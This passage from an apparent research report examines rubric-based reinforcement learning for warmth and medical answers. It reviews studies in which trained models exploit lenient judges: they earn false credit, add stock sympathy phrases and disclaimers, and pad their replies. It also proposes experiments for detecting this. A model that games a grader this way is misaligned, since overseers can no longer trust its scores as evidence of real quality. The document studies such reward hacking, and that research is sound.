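Zhang and colleagues' results are more favourable to revision. They repeatedly asked a model to identify what distinguished two of the best available replies and add that difference to the rubric. Among high-quality replies, the rubric's agreement with the study's final judge rose from 40.3% to as much as 49.2%, counting ties as errors. Models trained on the most refined medical rubrics won 34.4% of comparisons with a stronger model, up from 21.7% with the initial rubrics. They also kept improving for longer before over-optimization set in. These results match the first column of the prediction table.

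It is weak evidence about warmth, however. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the replies, a deliberate choice to rule out mismatched preferences. The experiment therefore shows that a model can gradually list more of its own preferences, but people's sense of warmth may be harder to list. Very few of the revisions concerned manner. In the medical domain, 0.5% of revisions changed how the rubric assessed communication quality or tone.

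### Why survival leaves the question open

In the illustrative example, a gain would have a 20% chance of surviving naive raters if the rubric was badly written and a 10% chance if no list can capture warmth. Survival would lower the probability that no list can capture warmth from 50% to 33%, a bigger change than a collapse would produce. But this assumes that survival is less likely if no list can capture warmth, which may not be true.

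Training can make a model warm even if the rubric doesn't capture warmth. The model first learned to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which probably included sincere letters of condolence. Such letters often name a feeling and offer help. If training rewards those two things, the model may shift towards that whole way of writing and start mentioning the football too, although the rubric doesn't include it.

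*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) similarly treats criteria as signs that become more likely as the underlying quality increases. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where answers to exam questions indicate how good a student is at mathematics but don't define mathematical ability. A few good signs may be enough to guide training even if no list of signs would be complete.

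The evidence that this happens is indirect. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models improved substantially at tasks with checkable answers despite spurious rewards. Those rewards can't have taught the models how to do the tasks, so they may have brought out something the models had already learned. No known experiment has tested this for warmth.

One way to find out whether a rubric captures warmth is to apply it to replies that the trained model didn't write. The attack step in *RubricArmor* would work well here, with people as the attackers. They would try to write cold replies that meet every criterion. For the example rubric this is easy:

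> You're sad. That's normal. I can help. Anything else?

This reply scores 1.0 without being warm. If people can still write replies like it after many revisions of the rubric, the rubric hasn't captured warmth, even if naive raters love everything the trained model writes.

A gain can also survive because the new raters respond to the same surface cues as the training judge. This may have happened in a study by Wang and colleagues. A model trained with a bonus for praising itself scored lower than one trained without the bonus on a test of following instructions (23.7 compared with 33.3), but higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 compared with 8.5), where a language model compares replies in pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the language model judge may have favored the habits the self-praising model had picked up.

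*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings as its main standard for how models behave, because language-model judges may share biases with the models they rate. But people respond to surface cues too. Gueorguieva and colleagues' raters gave high ratings to replies that mostly followed one template, and the ratings alone can't show whether the template was warm or only seemed warm.

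Testers could add "I'm so sorry for your loss" to a curt reply and ask naive raters to score both versions. If the sentence raises people's ratings as much as it raises the judge's, agreement between people and the judge is poor evidence that the model has learned more than stock phrases. Testers could also have each person read ten replies from the same model in a row, because a formula that works once may become obvious when repeated.

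### The transfer ratio

"Survived" and "collapsed" are crude descriptions, since most gains will shrink to some extent. The transfer ratio, a measure defined for this report, is the gain under a new test divided by the gain under the training rubric. Both gains have to be on the same scale, and the simplest choice is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model's reply beats the untrained model's. A win rate of 0.5 means no difference, so with $w$ for the win rate:

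$$T = \frac{w_{\text{new}} - 0.5}{w_{\text{rubric}} - 0.5}$$

If the trained model wins 80% of comparisons under the rubric and 55% with naive raters,

$$T = \frac{0.55 - 0.50}{0.80 - 0.50} = \frac{0.05}{0.30} \approx 0.17$$

About a sixth of the gain has transferred. A ratio of 1 would mean all of it had, and a negative ratio would mean naive raters preferred the untrained model.

The ratio is only as precise as the win rates. With 400 independent comparisons, the 95% interval around a win rate of 0.55 runs from about 0.50 to 0.60, so the transfer ratio could be between 0 and 0.33, even before allowing for uncertainty about the 0.80. The ratio is even less reliable when the gains are small. A model that wins 52% of the time under the rubric and 55% with naive raters has a ratio of 2.5, which means almost nothing. Anyone who reports the ratio should also report both win rates.

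Careless raters also reduce the ratio. Suppose that naive raters would prefer the trained model 80% of the time if they paid attention, but choose at random in half of the comparisons. The model's win rate falls to 65% and the ratio to 0.5, even though all of the warmth is real. Testers can estimate how careless raters are by giving some pairs of replies to several people and checking how often they agree.

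A ratio below 1 is to be expected even from a score with no systematic faults. Gao and colleagues consider a score that equals the true quality plus independent random noise. Selecting replies with high scores then partly selects for lucky noise. If both the quality and the noise follow normal distributions, the expected true gain is the gain in the score multiplied by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

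When the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. This figure is for scores, and win rates would give a somewhat different one. So the question for warmth is whether its ratio is lower than that of other traits under the same training.

*STAR-GRPO* (2026) reports two related measures. One is the gap between the training judge's score and an independent judge's, and the other is an "overclaim" fraction, the share of positive criteria that the training judge credits and the independent judge rejects. Its method reduced the gap from 0.29 to 0.23 and the overclaim fraction from 0.25 to 0.22. The overclaim fraction is useful for looking for judge error, but it needs a second judge who uses the rubric, so it can't be calculated for naive raters. A gap between two scores may exist before training starts if one judge is more lenient than the other. Comparing the trained model with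 the untrained one largely removes that problem, because a lenient judge is lenient to both.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Campbell and Fiske (1959) addressed a version of this problem in psychology. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, they argued that any single test score mixes the trait a researcher wants to measure with effects of the method. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods. Different ways of measuring the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and a measure should agree less with measures of other traits (discriminant validity).

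Campbell and Fiske found that published tests rarely did well. In a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy and honesty, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74. The children also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Its courtesy score correlated at 0.13 with classmates' ratings of courtesy and at 0.14 with their ratings of honesty. The classmates' ratings probably reflected a good opinion of the child in general more than courtesy. Similarly, a judge that scores all four warmth criteria in one reading may pass a reply on all of them because it makes a good impression.

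Another of their examples, an assessment study of clinical psychologists, is closer to warmth. Staff and teammates rated each psychologist on 22 traits, and the psychologists also rated themselves.

| Trait | Staff and teammates | Staff and self | Teammates and self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Cheerful | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Cool, aloof | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The correlations are higher for talkativeness, which anyone can observe, than for coolness, the closest trait on the list to a lack of warmth. Staff and teammates agreed moderately well about who was cool, but the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before giving their own. The most independent pair, teammates and the people they rated, didn't agree at all. Agreement about warmth can therefore be low for people as well as for language models, and high agreement may only mean that the judges had access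 to the same information. Self-ratings are also flawed, though, because people tended to describe themselves favourably.

The rewording test checks convergent validity. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models: if the method changes, for example through a paraphrase, but the trait stays the same, the score should be stable. Naive raters are a stronger test because they differ from the training judge in more ways. Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree and reserve the word "validity" for agreement between methods that are as different as possible.

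Discriminant validity seems to get less attention in studies of rubric training, but it matters because training can make replies longer, more fluent or more agreeable as well as warmer. Suppose naive raters choose the trained model's reply as warmer 70% of the time, and another group chooses it as better written 72% of the time. The first result alone would look like a success, but the second suggests that training may have given the replies a general polish that people call warmth when asked about warmth.

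When two methods disagree, Campbell and Fiske recommend considering several explanations. Both methods may be inadequate, or one may measure something else. The trait may also be "not a functional unity", meaning that what looks like one trait is a collection of tendencies tied to particular tests. For warmth, this would mean that naive raters are not all responding to the same quality. One person might like the offer to write out what to say to the registrar, and another might find it businesslike. A rubric would then fail with naive raters because they disagree with each other, and asking a judge for an overall impression of warmth wouldn't help either.

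### A comparison that could separate the explanations

The following design is this report's own proposal, and nobody is known to have carried it out. All the training runs start from the same model and use the same prompts and training judge.

In the main part, the designers train a model on the first warmth rubric, and naive raters compare its replies with the starting model's. The designers then look for replies that got full marks but struck the raters as cold, revise the criteria, and train a fresh copy of the starting model. They do this three times, with new raters each time. The criteria must not use the word "warm" or close synonyms, or ask about the reply as a whole.

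The most important result is the win rate with naive raters after each revision. The transfer ratio can mislead because its denominator, the gain under the rubric, changes with the rubric. If a stricter rubric halved that gain, the ratio would double even if no reply became warmer.

A separate set of models trains on one question, "Is this reply warm?", which the judge answers on a scale from 1 to 10. If the judge can recognize warmth but nobody can itemize it, these models should do better with naive raters than any of the rubric-trained ones. In other domains, Gunjal and colleagues trained a baseline model on a single overall rating, and *ARES* (2026) compares several rewards using the same data and training method. Its average benchmark scores were 49.5 with a judge that had no rubric, 51.8 with a general rubric and 52.7 with rubrics written for each question. The question-specific rubrics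 had their biggest advantage over the general rubric, 9.2 points, on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, where lists should work well. If a single question beat the rubrics for warmth, it would reverse the usual result.

The designers also put two other traits through the same revisions. One should be easy to itemize. Formality is a reasonable choice, with criteria such as full sentences, no slang and no contractions. Before any training, the designers should check that people who follow this list produce writing that strangers consider formal. If the revisions fail for formality, the fault is probably in the procedure. The other trait should be hard to define but not evaluative, such as sounding like speech, because Väyrynen's comparison with "horse" and "red" suggests that difficulty in defining a trait may have nothing to do with evaluation.

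| Result with naive raters | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|
| Revisions close the gap for warmth about as well as for formality | The first warmth rubric was badly written |
| The gap closes for both controls but not for warmth, and the single-question models do well | Warmth is unitemizable |
| The gap closes for formality but not for warmth or sounding like speech | Loosely bounded concepts in general are hard to itemize |
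| The gap stays open for all three traits | The revision procedure, the judge or the amount of training is at fault |
| The gap stays open for warmth, and the single-question models also do badly | The judge can't recognize warmth, or the raters don't agree about it |

The controls also make the 0.2 in the Bayesian example defensible. If the designers have just produced a good rubric for sounding like speech, lack of skill is a less plausible explanation for their failure with warmth. It is still a possible one, because somebody else might find the list they missed, and no finite number of revisions can prove that there isn't one.

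A fair comparison also needs similar amounts of optimization, which is difficult to arrange. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that when a judge gives one overall verdict, each criterion influences it only in proportion to its weight. In the usual logistic model of choice, the information a comparison provides about a criterion scales with the square of that weight. For two similar replies, a criterion with a quarter of the weight would get at most about a sixteenth of the information it would get from a separate judgment. The single-question models may therefore learn more slowly, and after the same number of steps they could look worse only because they had learned less.

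Matching the runs by how far each model has moved from its starting point isn't safe either. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves a model much further, measured by KL divergence, than a simpler optimization method does for a similar result, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. The comparison is safer in this design because all the models would train with the same algorithm, but a model can still drift in ways unrelated to the reward. It would be better to save copies throughout each run, let one group of naive raters choose the best copy from each, and have a second group compare the chosen copies.

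With four versions of each rubric, three traits and three repeats, the design takes 36 training runs, and the single-question models add nine more. The designers could first try best-of-$n$ sampling, the simpler method in Gao and colleagues' comparison, which needs no training. The untrained model writes $n$ replies to each prompt and the scorer keeps the best one. For any scorer, the KL divergence is then $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.84 for 16 replies, so the amount of optimization is matched automatically. Ties complicate this, since a four-item rubric will often give several of the 16 replies full marks, and choosing among them at random is weaker selection than the formula assumes.

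## Experiments that replace the judge or take away its rubric

Nobody has run that comparison for warmth, but researchers have tried parts of it on medical and scientific answers. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published one such study in May 2026. They had stronger judges mark the trained models' replies against the same rubrics, then had judges who couldn't see the rubrics compare the replies.

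### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained their main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, separately on medical and science questions. In each subject they trained it once with a weak judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and changed nothing else. They used 12,519 medical questions for training and 1,391 for testing, and 19,806 science questions for training and 2,201 for testing. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection generated automatically from reference answers. As a reference judge they used a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), whose marks were not used in training.

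Before training, they compared each judge's marks with the panel's majority verdict. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and its mistakes mostly gave too much credit. In science, 20% of its marks gave credit where the panel did not, and only 4% withheld credit that the panel gave.

A model can learn to exploit this generosity. To measure how far it does, Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate. They saved a copy of the model every 25 training steps and had each copy answer the same 300 test prompts. For each criterion $k$, with weight $w_k$, let $N_k$ be 1 if the training judge credits it now but did not credit it for the previous copy, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel judges reject it. The exploitation rate is

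$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria with weights 3, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 2. The rate is then 2/8, or 25%. If even one panel judge had credited that criterion, the rate would be zero, so the measure probably understates the problem.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
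|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the newly earned credit was false. Training did produce real improvement at first, and the panel's score for the weak-judge medical model rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250. The panel's score then stopped rising and was 0.36 at step 450, while the training judge's score kept going up. A larger model didn't help. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with versions of Qwen2.5 two and more than four times the size, the rate of false credit again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

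The medical results also held up on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The weak-judge model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The strong-judge model reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

The panel's members are language models, so their verdicts need checking too. On a separate set of replies marked by medical and science experts, they scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on a measure that averages accuracy over passes and fails. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, but GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both, about the same as the panel. So some of the 15–28% of new credit that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been deserved. The rise under the weak judge is harder to attribute to panel error, because the panel's standards stayed the same throughout.

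### How judges give false credit

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of false credit. A language model wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each, and a second model sorted the diagnoses into three groups of similar size.

In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit for a criterion with several parts when only some of them were met. A warmth judge would make this mistake if it gave "you must be so sad" full credit for the criterion "names the feeling and connects it to something the user said".

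In 35% the judge gave credit for implied content, the error that would raise Reply B's score under the warmth rubric.

The remaining 29% were loose matches, in which the judge accepted a related idea or only the right topic. An example would be counting "I'm so sorry for your loss" as validation, when it expresses sympathy but doesn't tell the man his reaction makes sense.

The weak judge gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one. But each kind of mistake made up nearly the same share of the total for both judges, and those shares hardly changed during training. Better judges seem to make the same kinds of mistakes, but fewer of them.

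It is debatable whether the second group would count as mistakes when a judge is grading warmth. If a medical criterion requires the reply to state a dose, the judge shouldn't infer one. But understanding Reply B includes seeing that it recognizes grief without using the word. A judge that credits what a reply implies might judge warmth well even though it misapplies the rubric, and the exploitation rate would count this as a mistake.

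*MetaRubric* (2026) describes another error, "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high mark for empty assurances or generic safety advice although the required content is missing. In some cases the judge still gave the high mark after the researchers deleted the passage meant to justify it. Removing one such mark could change a reply's GRPO advantage from positive to negative. This error seems especially likely with warmth, since "I'm here to support you through this difficult time" could easily earn credit for offering support.

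### Planting a bias in the judge

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B changes all of the judge's scoring tendencies at once, so the comparison shows that the choice of judge matters but not which tendency caused the harm. Wang and colleagues built their testing environment, CHERRL, to answer that question. They add a bonus for a chosen feature themselves, so they know exactly which feature is over-rewarded, and they can track the rubric score separately. They also trained their small model, Qwen3-4B, without the bonus, so a difference between the two versions can be attributed to the bonus.

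One of the four biases rewarded something close to stock warmth, in the form of blessings and reassuring, friendly closings. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training on HealthBench prompts raised the score to 47.4 without this bias but only to 43.2 with it, so the bias eliminated nearly all of the gain.

The model also learned this habit faster than any other. Wang and colleagues date the start of exploitation to step 68, compared with step 460 for self-praise on the same prompts. Their explanation is that some habits are already common in good answers. In the first 60 steps, friendly closings were about as common in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, while self-praise was more common in unsuccessful ones. Ordinary training therefore discouraged self-praise for a while but not friendly closings. If this is right, a warmth judge that overrates "I'm so sorry" would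 be exploited early, since many sincere replies contain it. This explanation is tentative, though, because exploitation occurred in only six runs. On a second set of prompts, about following instructions, the model never picked up the friendly closings.

CHERRL shows that a known flaw in the judge is enough to cause box-ticking without any change to the rubric, but it doesn't show how often real judges have such a flaw. The rubric score also comes from a language model with its own biases, and those biases would affect both the models trained with the bonus and those trained without it.

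The same experiments suggest that box-ticking may be hard to see in individual replies. Wang and colleagues showed a language model a few samples from each of 16 points in training, one point at a time, and asked it to look for exploitation. It did not flag the friendly closings. An automated investigator that ran on the same underlying model but could compare early and late replies placed the start of the closings at step 75, only seven steps late. Judges who see one warm reply at a time could also miss a repeated formula.

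### The same replies without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then used 500 prompts to compare the untrained model with the medical model trained with the strong judge, the run in which judge error mattered least. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

Excluding ties, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of 432 prompts (70%). Across all 432, it won 86% of comparisons with the rubric and 18% without. The transfer ratio is therefore about −0.89, which means the gain reversed almost completely.

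The judges without the rubric also rated each reply from 1 to 7 on several dimensions.

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model's replies were nearly three times as long, at about 5,800 characters instead of 2,100. Length may also explain part of the fall in correctness. Judges had to count false claims and give the lowest rating for five or more, so a long reply could get a lower rating than a short one with the same proportion of errors.

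The judges' instructions named five dimensions, none of which was warmth, and described what low and high ratings meant for each. They also said that a long list with several mistakes should score below a shorter, accurate reply. So the judges had a short rubric, and it penalized the trained model's worst tendency. The reversal shows that the training rubric omitted things these instructions included. It doesn't show which replies the judges would have preferred if asked only which was better.

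In the other runs, the judges without the rubric also favoured the untrained model, though less strongly when the training judge was stronger. GPT-5.4's scores for overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science they fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Each figure comes from a single training run, so part of any difference could be chance.

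*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeats the comparison with newer models and three training runs per subject. Two judges that saw no rubric compared each trained model with the untrained one. The table gives the untrained model's share of the wins, excluding ties and cases where swapping the order of the replies changed a judge's verdict.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
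| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The medical reversal appears again. In science, the two judges gave opposite verdicts on the same pairs, so a researcher using only one would have reported either a clear survival or a clear collapse, depending on the judge. Rubric-free results from a single judge are therefore weak evidence.

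In dialogue and writing, which are closer to warmth than medicine is, both judges preferred the rubric-trained model, though only narrowly in one case. A gain in warmth would therefore not necessarily collapse as the medical gains did. The paper does not firmly explain the improvement in writing, but suggests that the writing models may work added material into a piece, while the medical models tack it on at the end.

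### Criteria for merits and criteria for faults

Mahmoud and colleagues examined the rubrics for the cause of the medical reversal. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what each one rewards. Criteria that reward a reply for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that reward it for avoiding a fault, such as a false statement or an invented detail, carried 8.6%. The rest fitted neither group.

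During training, the share of criteria in the first group that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. For the second group, it fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, where the share rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Disclaimers are easy to add because the same sentence works for many questions. For specific medical statements, which carried about half of the total weight, the share rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

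The example warmth rubric is even more one-sided, because none of its original four items penalizes a fault. Adding the fifth item, which penalizes replies that could be sent to any bereaved person, would put a third of the weight on avoiding a fault.

The evidence that the imbalance caused the long replies is correlational. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed each prompt through training, replies that met more of the inclusion criteria were also longer (a correlation of 0.53), while meeting the fault criteria had no relation to length. But length and the inclusion score both rose during training, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. A stronger test would be to change the balance of the rubric and retrain the model, which the researchers leave for future work.

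Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the two medical models on HealthBench, where fault criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. The verdicts with and without the rubric now agreed on 58.5% of prompts, up from 27.8%, and the trained model's overall rating without the rubric fell by only 0.24. They consider these smaller effects consistent with the better balance. The balance could explain the closer agreement but not the smaller drop in ratings without the rubric, because the judges giving those ratings never saw the HealthBench criteria and the model hadn't trained on them. The prompts must have made some difference too.

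### Are faults harder to list than merits?

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics become so lopsided because a writer can list the facts and warnings an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could be misleading, padded, off the point or subtly false. This might mean that rubric writers should put more work into listing faults. It might also mean that a list of faults can never be complete.

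Their own results mostly support the first reading. The trained model became less concise, relevant and correct, and the instructions for the judges without the rubric covered each of these qualities in a line or two. A criterion like "contains no false statement" is easy to write and rules out every false statement a medical reply could make, but it is difficult to check.

Badly written rubrics are also a plausible explanation, because RubricHub's were generated automatically. *RubricBench* (2026) finds that judges do persistently worse with rubrics they write themselves than with human-written ones, even with more computing time. One existing method, RIFL, appends a fixed set of penalties for known failures to the rubric. Yang and colleagues mention it in their paper on rubric dropout and object to the extra work of writing the penalties.

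The list of warmth criteria may still be impossible to finish, because a model under pressure may find a fault that nobody has listed yet, just as mentioning the football got round the fifth criterion. A more general criterion would be harder to evade. The judges' instructions described a perfectly concise reply as one in which "every sentence earns its place", and something similar could be written for warmth. But a judge would have to read the whole reply and decide what each sentence did for this particular man. That is close to asking whether the reply is warm, so the judgement would depend little on the list.

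*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports experiments that bear on whether missing penalties were the cause. The researchers kept the wording of the medical criteria and changed only how the judge's marks were converted into a reward. They used a language model to score each model's replies on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the share of detailed HealthBench criteria that the replies met. Appropriateness is based on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. A typical one is whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly.

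| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with important criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with a description of failure | 36.8 | 35.0 |

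In a weighted sum, a model can make up for missing the most important decision by adding easy items, such as a reminder to drink water. Grouping prevents this within each group, because missing one item forfeits the whole group's weight. Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without any new penalties, and a single overall score recovered slightly more. Descriptions of failure added only about two points to the rewritten groups. So the absence of penalties can't fully explain the medical collapse. But none of the rewards restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level, and the remaining gap is compatible with either reading.

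Grouping the criteria would do little to improve the example warmth rubric. Grouping helps when a model skips a difficult criterion and meets easy ones instead. Reply A meets all four criteria, so it would get full marks however they were grouped. A single overall score, like the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues tried, is more promising.

In a repeat of the weighted-sum runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. If excessive training had been the only problem, it should have risen first. Models that learned by imitating the best of six replies by rubric score reached 66.3, well above the untrained model. Those replies came with the dataset, so their original quality may account for much of the improvement. But the result shows that a rubric can be useful for choosing among decent replies and still be harmful as a target for reinforcement learning.

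*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of legal work, gives some support to doubts about rubrics. Practising lawyers assessed documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. They scored some documents with rubrics written by legal experts, which included penalties for irrelevant or invented material. In other cases they read two documents and chose the better one. The rankings from these choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the rankings from the rubrics. The gap was much smaller for single judgments, where the choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and the rubrics 54.2%.

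The paper suggests that experienced lawyers may recognize qualities they would find difficult to list in advance. Comparing two documents may also be easier than scoring one, whatever the criteria. The experiment changed both things at once, so it can't separate these explanations. It does show that a rubric written by experts and containing penalties can work badly even when no model has trained against it.

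All of these problems arose with medical, scientific and legal documents. Few people would say that a sound answer about a fever is beyond description in the way that tact is supposed to be, though a defender of shapelessness might say that the faults are hard to list because "bloated" and "misleading" are evaluative words. As Väyrynen argued about "horse" and "red", concepts that aren't evaluative are often hard to spell out too. If designers can't list everything that makes a reply cold, they have the same difficulty as the writers of medical rubrics.

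## Experiments that change the criteria or hide them from the model

A model that trains on the same criteria at every step has time to learn how to game each one. Yang and colleagues, also at Scale AI, tried to prevent this with rubric dropout, which bases the reward on a new random selection of criteria at every step. Throughout training, they tested their models on questions and criteria that weren't used to train them, so their August 2026 paper also shows how well ordinary rubric training holds up when the criteria change.

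### New criteria, then a new judge

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics from RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps they tested the medical models on the 1,000 difficult prompts in HealthBench-Hard and the science models on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. For ResearchQA they report results only on the 368 prompts that don't occur in the training data. GPT-4o-mini scored every reply, and so did a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs twenty times as much.

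The medical run mentioned earlier, whose reference score fell after step 240 while the training judge's score kept rising, used the largest model and no dropout. Both scores come from HealthBench-Hard, so the prompts and criteria were new for both judges. Compared with the training reward, then, the reference score changes the prompts, the criteria and the judge all at once. Averages over steps 400 to 600 partly separate these changes. (The middle row adds the reported gap between the two judges to the reference score.)

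| What the 8B model's replies were scored on | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts and criteria, training judge | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| New prompts and criteria, training judge | 68.5% | 87.6% |
| New prompts and criteria, reference judge | 28.2% | 50.4% |

In science, the new prompts and criteria lowered the score by about 7 points, and the new judge lowered it by another 37. Some of this has nothing to do with training, because HealthBench-Hard is difficult for any model and GPT-4o-mini is a generous judge to begin with. But in the medical run, the gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 points during training, so the model was getting better at earning undeserved credit, even on criteria it had never trained on.

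A habit that pleases the judge can survive a change of criteria as easily as a real improvement can. So if a warmth-trained model kept its score under a reworded rubric with the same judge, that would be weak evidence that its replies were warm.

Yang and colleagues argue that a biased reference judge can't explain the decline, because a fixed bias would move the whole curve up or down but wouldn't make it bend downwards while the other judge's curve rose. They accept that the reference judge's errors might change as the replies change. The replies from late in training support their argument, since they were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. In science, every late reply ran to the length limit.

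### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric dropout uses the same subset of at least three criteria to reward all sixteen replies in a group, so their rewards remain comparable. The judge still marks the full rubric, so the method requires no extra judging.

With the four-item warmth rubric, dropout could remove only one item at a time. Without "names the user's feeling", Reply A scores 8/8 and Reply B scores 6/8, or 0.75. Without "validates the feeling", Reply B scores 3/7, or 0.43. Reply A gets full marks whichever item is missing, so dropout would never make Reply B score higher.

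The method works against narrower tricks. Let $\delta_k$ be a reply's mark on criterion $k$ minus the group's average mark, and let $u$ be the reply's weighted lead over its group. If each criterion has a probability $f$ of dropping out, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\,u_{\text{full}}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one reply leads its group by 6 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 2 points on each of three criteria. At 50% dropout, both have an expected lead of 3 points, but the variance is 0.25 × 36 = 9 for the first and 0.25 × 12 = 3 for the second. The first reply's reward is noisier, so the model should learn more slowly to write replies like it. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism. This method would treat a formula that meets several criteria at once, as Reply A does,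 the same way as a broadly better reply.

The table gives the 8B model's reference scores.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak in the run without dropout and 16.4 points in the run that dropped half the criteria. In medicine, the peaks were almost the same with and without dropout, so a developer who knew when to stop training would have gained very little from it. When 60% of the medical criteria were dropped, the late score was 27.7%, slightly below that of the run without dropout.

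Nearly every setting had only one training run. The exception was the 4B medical model at 50% dropout, whose two runs averaged 23.1% and 26.2% over the late steps. That 3.1-point difference suggests how much chance may matter, and it is larger than the 8B model's medical gain of 1.9 points. The science gain of 7 points is harder to attribute to chance, and at every model size at least one dropout setting beat the run without dropout in both subjects.

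The gains also varied by type of criterion. At step 600, the reference judge passed the 8B medical model on 31.3% of context-awareness criteria without dropout and 44.0% with half the criteria dropped. For communication, the closest of these categories to warmth, the figures were 35.4% and 35.9%.

### Tests in which the gains transferred

Other researchers report that gains from rubric training did carry over to new tests. Gunjal and colleagues tested their models on HealthBench and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) held back part of a large collection of rubrics for testing. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to follow instructions and then tested it on moral, legal and narrative reasoning.

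| Test | What was new | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, HealthBench | Questions and criteria | GPT-4o-mini, also the training judge, in the paper's first version |
| Gunjal and colleagues, GPQA-Diamond | Questions and answer format | An answer key |
| Bhattarai and colleagues, held-out rubrics | Questions and criteria, from the same document collection | A language model with each question's rubric |
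| *QUBRIC*, moral and legal reasoning | Subject, questions, criteria and judge | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| *QUBRIC*, narrative reasoning | Subject, questions and answer format | An answer key |

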